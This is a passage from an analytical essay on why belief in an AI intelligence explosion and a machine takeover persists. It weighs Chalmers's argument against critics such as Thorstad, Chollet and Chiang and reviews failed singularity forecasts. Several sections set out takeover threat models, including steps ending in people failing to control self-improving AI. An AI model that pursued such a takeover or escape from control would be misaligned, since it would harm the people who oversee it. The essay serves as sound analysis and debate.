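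A sharper contradiction comes from a group that included Boyer and Parren themselves. *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions* (Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) reports six online studies in which Americans decided which stories to pass on. In the first two, people more often chose positive, calm stories. Emotional stories did better in two later studies of what people would tell their friends. The researchers concluded that none of the major theories easily explained all the results.

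Other experiments support a general preference for bad news. In *The Sky Is Falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story with good, bad and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people interpreted the ambiguous events more negatively as the story moved along the chain. Jagiello and Hills (2018) passed messages about risks along chains of eight people. According to the Neuroscience News article *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds*, showing people balanced facts a second time did not stop alarm from growing. If that holds for AI, a sceptic's calm article may do less to reduce alarm than its author hopes.

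Anxiety doesn't seem to make people pass on more bad news, and stress may make them pass on less. Bebbington and colleagues predicted that anxious people would pass on more, but found that they didn't. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, people read articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and wrote to someone else about it. Negative statements made up 36% of the articles and 43% of the messages by unstressed people, but only 37% of those by people under stress. So it would be rash to attribute interest in the singularity to public anxiety.

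*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022), a review of this research, separates choosing to hear something, remembering it and choosing to pass it on. A preference found at one stage need not exist at the others, which may explain some of the conflicting results. The review also reports that a story's content, including threats and negative emotion, influenced whether people passed it on more than the storyteller's prestige did. That counts somewhat against Dennett's emphasis on illustrious converts, although fame may increase belief more than retelling.

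These experiments make it likely that bad news has some advantage over good news in conversation. It is less certain that danger has an extra advantage of its own. Any such advantage may also matter less online, where people can share an article without remembering it. This is an important limit, because much of the public now encounters warnings about AI through news reports and links.

### Why a detailed scenario seems likelier

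Threat bias concerns how much attention and belief people give to a danger, while another mental habit affects how probable a story seems once it has a plot. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, described the conjunction effect, in which people may judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

They had tested it on 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

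An invasion and a break in relations can't be more likely together than a break in relations alone, because every case of both includes the break. The longer description seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Adding a detail can make a story easier to imagine, but it also adds something that could be wrong.

Dennett's definition of the singularity combines two claims, that AI surpasses its creators and that it takes over the world. Good's explosion requires only the growth in intelligence, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines. The takeover is what makes the story frightening. Adding it must make the story less probable than the growth in intelligence alone, but may make it feel more probable because it fits so many familiar films.

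A sceptic can put numbers on this. Suppose that a catastrophic intelligence explosion requires five things:

1. AI systems learn to do AI research as well as people.
2. They can do it cheaply enough to run in large numbers.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find.
4. Shortages of chips, data or electricity do not stop the process.
5. People fail to control the result.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, each one sounds likely, but the chance that they all happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who finds every step likely may therefore be far too confident in the conclusion.

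That calculation assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. But the steps are probably connected. If AI systems become excellent researchers, they may also find ways to run more cheaply and use fewer chips. Suppose that the first step has an 80% chance, and that each later step has a 95% chance *once the earlier ones have happened*. The chance of all five is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 65%, nearly twice the earlier answer.

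There may also be several routes to the same end. Vinge listed four routes to a superhuman mind, and Forethought described separate loops in software, chip technology and chip production. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Routes that could fail for the same reason, such as a collapse in funding, would add less. And a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps at 80% give a combined chance of 11%, even if they describe the same events as the original five.

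So the conjunction effect is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about how machines will take over, especially one with dates and a named culprit. It is a much weaker objection to the general claim that machines might come to improve machines, because that claim doesn't specify how. The list above also includes people failing to control the result, which an intelligence explosion doesn't require.

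Some critics have listed the steps an intelligence explosion would require without multiplying their probabilities. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who later declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey, did this for Edge in 2015. In an extract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org Contributors Discuss the Future of AI*, he names four abilities a system would need: experimenting on the world, discovering simplifying patterns, designing new computing methods, and giving the resulting systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He knew of no system that had done all this, but he wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He thought the last step was the dangerous one and that engineers could prevent it by limiting resources.

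### Hopeful versions spread too

Cheerful versions of the singularity have done very well, which suggests that fear is not the main thing keeping the idea alive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) divided believers into optimists, who hoped for an end to disease and longer lives, and pessimists, who were in the news that month. Among the Edge contributors, the software artist Scott Draves welcomed the prospect of "an explosion of thinking and awareness".

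Heath and colleagues pointed out that some very successful rumours are pleasant, such as a chain letter of the late 1990s promising that Bill Gates would pay $1,000 to everyone who helped him test an e-mail program. In wartime, people pass on "pipe dreams" that peace is just around the corner. The singularity may appeal both to listeners who hope for immortality and to those who fear extinction. Neil Gershenfeld, another Edge contributor, observed that with new technologies "we've never not been simultaneously doomed and about to be saved".

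Emotion explains researchers' views less well. AI Impacts showed them an argument about a feedback loop that mentioned neither robots nor catastrophe, and about three in ten thought it more likely right than wrong. Some of them may have been thinking of the frightening version as they answered, but threat bias can't fully explain why people accept an argument that mentions no threat.

People can also believe reassurance because it is comfortable. If an intelligence explosion is impossible, nobody has to worry about it, governments needn't regulate it, and companies can carry on as they are. People preferred calm, positive stories in the experiments by Van Leeuwen and colleagues, which suggests that soothing messages can have an advantage too. Reassuring predictions can also depend on several claims all being true. A confident prediction that AI will run short of data, investors will lose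 patience and regulators will then step in is wrong if any one of those things doesn't happen.

### An alarming story can be true

Stories about poisoned or booby-trapped Halloween sweets are among the best examples of what Dennett had in mind. Heath and colleagues cite a 1985 poll in which 60% of American parents feared that their children might become victims. The danger was conceivable, the imagined outcome was horrible, and checking the sweets took little effort. But when the sociologist Joel Best examined reported cases going back to 1958, he found that a few involved minor cuts and most of the rest were hoaxes.

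In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland gave a warning that would have sounded just as much like a legend. They argued that gases from refrigerators and spray cans, including deodorants, were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and the extra ultraviolet light could give people skin cancer. The warning had a plausible mechanism, a dreadful conclusion and a case for acting before anyone could see the damage.

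In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, and later measurements traced it to chlorine from these gases. Molina and Rowland had been right about the chlorine, but they had not foreseen that the worst damage would appear over Antarctica.

Both warnings were frightening and hard for an ordinary person to check, so a listener in 1975 could not have told them apart by their form. Best could investigate the Halloween stories because they described events that had supposedly already happened, and chemists could test the reactions that Molina and Rowland described. The equivalent for the singularity is to examine whether machines can do AI research and how much further progress that produces.

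Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A man may believe that his house is on fire because his smoke alarm is far too sensitive, and the house may still be on fire. Knowing about the alarm's fault gives him a reason to trust it less, but he still has to check for a fire.

Such explanations do have some force. Suppose a frightening story has a 90% chance of becoming popular if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Someone who gave it a 10% chance of being true before learning that it was popular should now give it about 11%. Its popularity is very weak evidence that it is true, so anyone who believes in the singularity only because many others do should be much less confident. But learning why the story is popular should return the estimate to 10%, not reduce it to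 zero.

That starting estimate could itself be too high if it came from a vivid film or instinctive fear. People who have a separate reason for it, such as Good's argument, have to judge whether that reason is sound. Learning about threat bias can make them more careful, but it can't replace that judgment.

*Machines Aren't Thinking "About" Anything* (Slingerland, 2015), another of the Edge essays, both explains the fear of AI and tries to refute it. Edward Slingerland, a scholar of Chinese thought, suggested that people fear AI because they imagine it as a cleverer version of themselves. He called this a natural mistake and thought a powerful screwdriver would be a better comparison. To refute the fear, he argued that desires to win and dominate come from natural selection, so a machine would not have them unless people built them in.

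That is a reason for doubting a robot takeover, and readers can assess it without knowing anything about the psychology of rumours. It is a weaker reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. Good's machines don't need desires of their own, since people could keep the loop running by telling them to design better machines.

In his opening, Dennett conceded that the singularity might be possible in principle, explained why people found it so persuasive, and moved on to his main complaint, that it distracts us from a nearer danger. His explanation gave readers a reason to be suspicious of how easily the idea had won them over, but he did not argue there that machines could not improve machines.

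## Why does the argument persuade people who have examined it?

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers, one of the "illustrious converts" Dennett named, rewrote Good's argument as a short series of premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then say which premise is false, and people who regard the brain as a physical mechanism tend to find each one modest. Most of the serious objections concern how fast or how far an intelligence explosion would go, so a reader can accept nearly all of them and still think that one could happen.

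### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. (Another philosopher, Massimo Pigliucci, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define these terms in a talk. The paper does define them.) The argument has three premises:

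1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, and would make a premise false. If it did count, Chalmers's claim would be true whether or not superintelligence arrived.

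The argument allows plenty of time, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, a complicated system whose parts obey physical laws. Such a system can in principle be simulated closely enough to reproduce what it does, and a simulated brain that behaved like a person would count as AI. Engineers may never build AI this way, but the example suggests that AI is possible. Chalmers also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have it, should be able to do so much faster. He later gave this second argument less weight, partly because evolution might have needed extraordinary luck. Our own existence can't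 tell us whether it did, because intelligent observers would exist only on planets where evolution had succeeded.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the first premise. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. John Searle argued that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine could design better computers without understanding anything.

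The second premise depends on whether people can improve the method they use to build the first AI. Chalmers points out that people already create human-level intelligence by having babies, but that better sex would not produce more intelligent ones. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. A critic who denies the second premise would have to suppose that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build.

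Chalmers regards the third premise, Good's loop, as the most open to challenge. It rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can build a correspondingly more intelligent machine. If each machine were 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 rounds would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if the gain halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

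Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. The example shows that the thesis can hold at one moment, but an explosion requires it to keep holding.

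Few of Chalmers's early critics took up this point. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to his paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, published the same year, Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics, only three of whom had engaged with his premises in detail. None of the 26 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although he thought his case might depend largely on it. Dennett, a milder sceptic, raised one concrete objection, that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

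### When does progress speed up?

Researchers who study the loop today often discuss the quality of AI software rather than its "intelligence". Quality here means roughly how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. The crucial number is the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

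Call software quality A and total effort E. In suitable units, A = E^r. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the size of this automated workforce is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double A, the workforce has to multiply E by 2^(1/r).
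2. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. The workforce is now twice as large, so it gets through research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

The table shows the result for three values of r if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | First five doublings, in months |
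|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. Even when r is 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more research than the one before, but progress speeds up because the workforce has grown by 100%. A sceptic therefore has to show that research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, not just that it gets harder.

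The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, since any step that still needed people would delay the rest. It also assumes that experiments don't run short of computing power, even though the supply stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. A thousand researchers working for a day must achieve as much as one working for a thousand days, which is unlikely if they duplicate one another's work. Finally, r must stay the same, although it would presumably fall as the software approached the best possible.

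Taken literally, the bottom row is absurd, because the first ten doublings take about 52 months and all the others, infinitely many of them, fit into the next six. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, isn't sure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that anyone working in the field believes this would happen. The equation treats progress as a smooth flow, whereas developers improve AI in rounds that each take time. Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If no round can take less than a week, there are at most 52 in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are.

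Ord thinks an explosion would plausibly have three phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over the research and each round of improvement became shorter. It would then continue at a very fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off. It might stop only at the limit of intelligence itself, but silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data could stop it at a much lower level.

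The human population has followed a similar course. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* cites it as a case in which r was above 1. Twice as many people could farm twice as much, and they could also think of better ways to farm, so output more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner. Thorstad uses the same history to warn against assuming that such growth will continue. A model published in 1960 projected that if it did, the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed.

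Both lessons are correct, since the acceleration transformed the planet and also came to an end. Defenders of the intelligence explosion now tend to forecast an explosion that also ends. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) put the chance at about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and also examined how much progress there would be before the process fizzled out.

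### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than an average person, through growth that accelerates for a long time. That claim sounds extraordinary, and he begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

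Chalmers's premises allow decades for each step, so steady doubling of intelligence, as in the middle row of the table, could be fast enough for his conclusion. Thorstad considers it too slow for what most people mean by an explosion, since doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence therefore applies with much less force to Chalmers than to people who expect a superintelligence within days.

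Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with machines wouldn't prevent it.

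Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteen-fold. But chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each one took only about 14% more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated enormously. Thorstad's figures therefore show that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

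The example is itself limited, partly because chipmakers also needed increasingly expensive factories, which more researchers could not have supplied. We can also infer little about AI software from a figure for chips, and the evidence on r for software is still weak, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues.

A similar dispute arose on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI, after Riley Harris posted a summary of Thorstad's paper. One reader objected that standard economic models predict runaway growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can do most kinds of work and its output can pay for more AI. Someone defending the paper replied that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle, and that advocates had yet to produce an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

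Bottlenecks are a harder problem for the argument. If AI eliminates 90 days of a 100-day research project but can't speed up the other ten, the project becomes ten times faster, and further improvements in AI won't make it any faster. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he finds it implausible that all these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

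Another of Harris's readers answered that researchers can often work around a shortage. If they run out of data, they can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. This works where one resource can replace another, but some delays cannot be avoided that way. Ord observes that even if a bottleneck limited AI research to ten times its present speed, people would face a decade of progress every year. He thinks this could be dangerous without any further acceleration.

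Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't go on shrinking them for much longer. Physical limits like this guarantee that growth in machine intelligence will end, but it could end well above the human level. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution has brought the brain close to the limits of physics.

Thorstad's last objection is that enormous increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits has also grown about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

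Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Researchers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, which Ord points out is a logarithmic scale. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves steadily by its rating and exponentially by its odds. This weakens Thorstad's objection, at least for chess and Go, but the choice of scale is awkward for his opponents too. Chalmers concedes that his own argument would fail on some scales, so anyone who predicts a machine "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person needs to explain what that means.

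Thorstad's objections are stronger against the evidence that advocates have offered. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and approaches infinity at 18 months. To make the model plausible, Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while people put roughly the same effort into improving them. But people had put in far more effort each decade, as the eighteen-fold increase in chip research shows. Thorstad concludes that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers has justified much confidence in an explosion. This is a reasonable conclusion about their two arguments, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

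### Can a mind improve itself?

Other critics question whether self-improvement makes sense at all. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture as well as a brain. A gifted child who grew up alone in a forest would not become a scientist. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". On this view, a cleverer brain in isolation would achieve little.

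In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to Chollet's mockery of believers for treating intelligence as a superpower. He answers that human intelligence would look like one to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 might look like magic to people in 1517. But the second comparison helps Chollet. Human brains barely changed in those five centuries, so the advances must have come from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions.

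Chalmers had already given a better reply to earlier critics who raised the same point. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, people can give AI systems robotic bodies and let them work among other intelligent systems. AI also starts with many of the advantages that the child in the forest lacked, because developers train it on what civilisation has written down. The workforce in the growth calculation would be huge numbers of AI systems doing research and sharing results, which is much more like a scientific community than an isolated brain.

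Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". If people can write a program that is better at programming than they are, and better programmers can always write proportionately better programmers, then programming ability will explode. This would matter only if other abilities, such as doing science, improved along with it. Chalmers regards that as an open question, though he expects that enough of them would. Part of Chollet's objection survives, because an AI would still have to learn some things by acting in the world and waiting to see what happened, which is another bottleneck.

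In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in 2021, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang noted that intelligent people have never been able to make themselves much more intelligent, and asked why an intelligent machine should be able to. Biologists have known for decades how the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm connect, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. Chiang thought it even less likely that a mind as complex as a human's could understand itself well enough to build a better one.

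In 2012, Chalmers had answered a similar objection from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought that building a superhuman machine would require complete self-knowledge. With machine learning or artificial evolution, developers can produce a capable system without knowing exactly how it works. They do something very like copying a system, changing the copies and keeping whichever does best on a test, which people can't do with their own brains.

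Chiang also used the example of a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's instructions into a form that a computer can run. A compiler that produces efficient programs becomes faster if it compiles its own code, but doing so a second time has no further effect because it has already made every improvement it can make. So a system can improve itself once without starting an intelligence explosion.

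A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley made the same point with a parody of Good's argument. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better ones, setting off an unstoppable "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit them anyway.

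The parody and the compiler both show that Good was too hasty in writing "unquestionably". An explosion requires each round of improvement to set off enough further improvement, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. But neither example shows that AI research fails to meet this condition. Chiang thought that human civilisation had improved its own powers through inventions such as writing. A large population of AI researchers might resemble a civilisation more than a compiler.

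Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011) that a "complexity brake" slows research. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more complicated they find it, and the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that understanding of human thought was advancing fast enough for the singularity Kurzweil predicted for 2045.

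In 2012 Chalmers answered the same worry from Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of literature and science, by allowing more time. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else mattered inside the brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was conceding much of Allen's case against Kurzweil, but he kept the first premise. Developers may not need to understand the brain if they can train machines to reach intelligence another way. Even Thorstad grants that AI would excel at one part of Allen's problem, keeping track of a large and growing body of knowledge.

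### What the objections leave standing

Allen and Greaves supposed that this kind of singularity might occur one day, and denied in their title only that it is near. Thorstad writes that his reasons for doubt don't make the hypothesis physically impossible. Chollet came closest to calling it impossible. He originally titled his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, but later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility".

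The few critics who reject the possibility outright mostly attack the first premise by denying that a machine could ever match a human mind. That won't persuade a reader who thinks the brain is a physical mechanism. It is also hard to believe that people are about as intelligent as anything can be. Drew McDermott, one of the outright sceptics Chalmers answered in 2012, agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed to build a civilisation were also the greatest possible.

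This helps to explain why expert criticism hasn't ended belief in the idea. Someone who reads all these objections may expect a slower, smaller or later explosion, but will still think that one could happen. That claim has lasted partly because it is so weak. One of Harris's readers asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would change Thorstad's mind. A sceptic could ask Chalmers a similar question, since no failure in the next fifty years would refute a prediction about the coming centuries.

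### Is a small chance enough?

Believers often cite the size of the stakes to argue that people should act on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers writes that one could bring a cure for all known diseases or an end to the human race, so even a small chance of it is worth thinking about. In 2012 he argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

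A rough calculation shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity, and a 10% chance that it would kill everybody. The chance of extinction is then 0.1%, which for eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. If a hundred researchers together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the disaster, they would save 8,000 lives on average, or 80 each, which is more good than most careers do.

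But every number in that calculation is invented, and the high stakes multiply any errors in the other numbers. The researchers save eight lives between them if their chance of success is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and none if their work is as likely to speed up a dangerous machine as to make it safer.

Taken further, this kind of reasoning could justify almost any alarm. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over ten pounds. If you think there is one chance in a billion that the threat is real, refusing would kill a thousand people on average, so you should pay. If you put the chance lower, the stranger only has to threaten more people. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is enough reason to believe in God. Yudkowsky, who came up with the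 name, worries about superintelligence as much as anyone but saw that something must be wrong with such reasoning.

The stranger's only evidence for the threat is the threat itself. A second stranger might just as easily promise to kill a trillion people if you *do* pay, and the two possibilities cancel out. Chalmers, by contrast, gives an argument whose premises people can examine, and researchers can try to measure whether AI speeds up AI research. He also asks for very little, since a hundred people would be a trivial share of the world's workforce. He points out that this leaves thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

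The reasoning justifies taking quite a few alarms seriously, though not all of them. Anyone with a coherent argument for a 1% chance of catastrophe can ask for a hundred researchers on the same grounds. The stakes can't justify much more than that until somebody shows that the probability is higher or that the work is likely to succeed. It would be a mistake to accept the idea because even a small chance justifies some research, and then act as if the chance were large.

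Thorstad's policy advice is mainly for people who act on the belief that a singularity has a large chance of happening. He concludes that nobody should currently place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, and that this makes several plans less urgent. One is the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous profits. He writes that governments and companies should make herculean efforts to adopt such clauses if a singularity is coming. The clauses are still important if AI develops more slowly, but they can wait a little longer.

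He applies the same reasoning to the fear of extinction. If machines improve gradually, no single project is likely to gain control of the world before others can respond, and people have time to notice and correct problems. Their descendants may also be richer and better informed, so it could make sense to leave them part of the work. People who still expect a catastrophe would have to explain how less powerful machines could cause one.

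This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Thorstad doesn't say how low his estimate is. A person could lack substantial confidence in an explosion and still give it a 5% chance, which is five times what Chalmers needs to justify his hundred researchers. Thorstad's conclusion also concerns a very large explosion. If AI made research only ten times faster, the world would still get much less of the extra time his reassurance depends on.

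Many researchers don't need the argument from small probabilities, since most of those who answered AI Impacts' question gave the feedback loop a much higher probability. Defenders have also become bolder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) begins from the claim that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. That claim is much easier to refute than one about a possibility spread over centuries, and the people who make it have to produce evidence.

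## How did the idea survive its failed predictions?

People have predicted dates for the arrival of superhuman machines since the 1960s. Some of those dates have passed without such machines appearing, and most of the well-known remaining ones fall between 2029 and 2045. The failed predictions damaged the idea less than one might expect, mainly because Good's argument is about what would happen once machines could do AI research, and until recently no machine could do much of it. Sceptics have also made confident predictions that failed, especially since 2022.

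### The main forecasts

The table lists the best-known forecasts up to 2005. One forecaster, Hans Moravec, was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who tried to work out how much computing power would match a human brain.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1974 | Enough computing power to match the brain in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme | Nobody made the effort |
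| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Still open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Household robots with lizard-like minds by 2010, human-level robots by 2040 | Wrong about 2010, still open for 2040 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 that would probably wipe out humanity | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | Missed |
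| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Still open |

Good was surer of the mechanism than of the timing from the start. In a single paper, he called the explosion itself unquestionable but his date only "more probable than not".

Vinge named specific years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. In a 2003 note included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought his range reasonable. The summary at the top of the 1993 paper is less careful, promising the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) allowed the first third of this century, which ends a few years after Vinge's range.

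Moravec's dates moved the most, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains why. In 1974 he estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers were using. He thought a project on the scale of the moon landings could assemble that much power in about ten years. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for such a project, so he allowed twenty years and a budget like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he stopped counting on special funding, raised his estimate for the brain to ten trillion operations per second, and calculated that prices would fall enough for a $10,000 computer to reach that speed in 2020 or 2030. A decade later he raised the estimate to 100 trillion, but prices had been falling faster than before, and he expected a $1,000 machine to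 reach that speed by about 2030.

That last forecast has held up well. By 2025 a graphics card costing around $2,000 could perform roughly 100 trillion simple operations per second. But the increase in computing power did not produce the robots Moravec expected. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 machines as big as people would be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage. The household robots people could buy that year were mostly small vacuum cleaners.

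Kurzweil has kept to his dates. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The computer must persuade judges that it is human, and each judge gets two hours with each candidate. Kurzweil also advertises his past accuracy, which he put at 86% in 2010, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces his marks for 108 predictions in a 1999 book. He judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", meaning they came true a few years late, and only one "just wrong". Even if his marks are fair, they are weak evidence for the 2029 prediction, because predicting portable computers is a different skill from predicting machines that think.

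Yudkowsky's early forecasts were the boldest and failed most clearly. Ben Garfinkel (*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*) reports that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, to arrive suddenly by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI. He insisted that this was a plan to change the future, not a projection of it, but he presumably thought the plan could work.

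Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete". He was about twenty in 1999, so it would be unfair to treat these forecasts as his considered opinion. They are still a reason to be careful about accepting his later views on trust, though readers who have examined his arguments for themselves don't need to rely on trust.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

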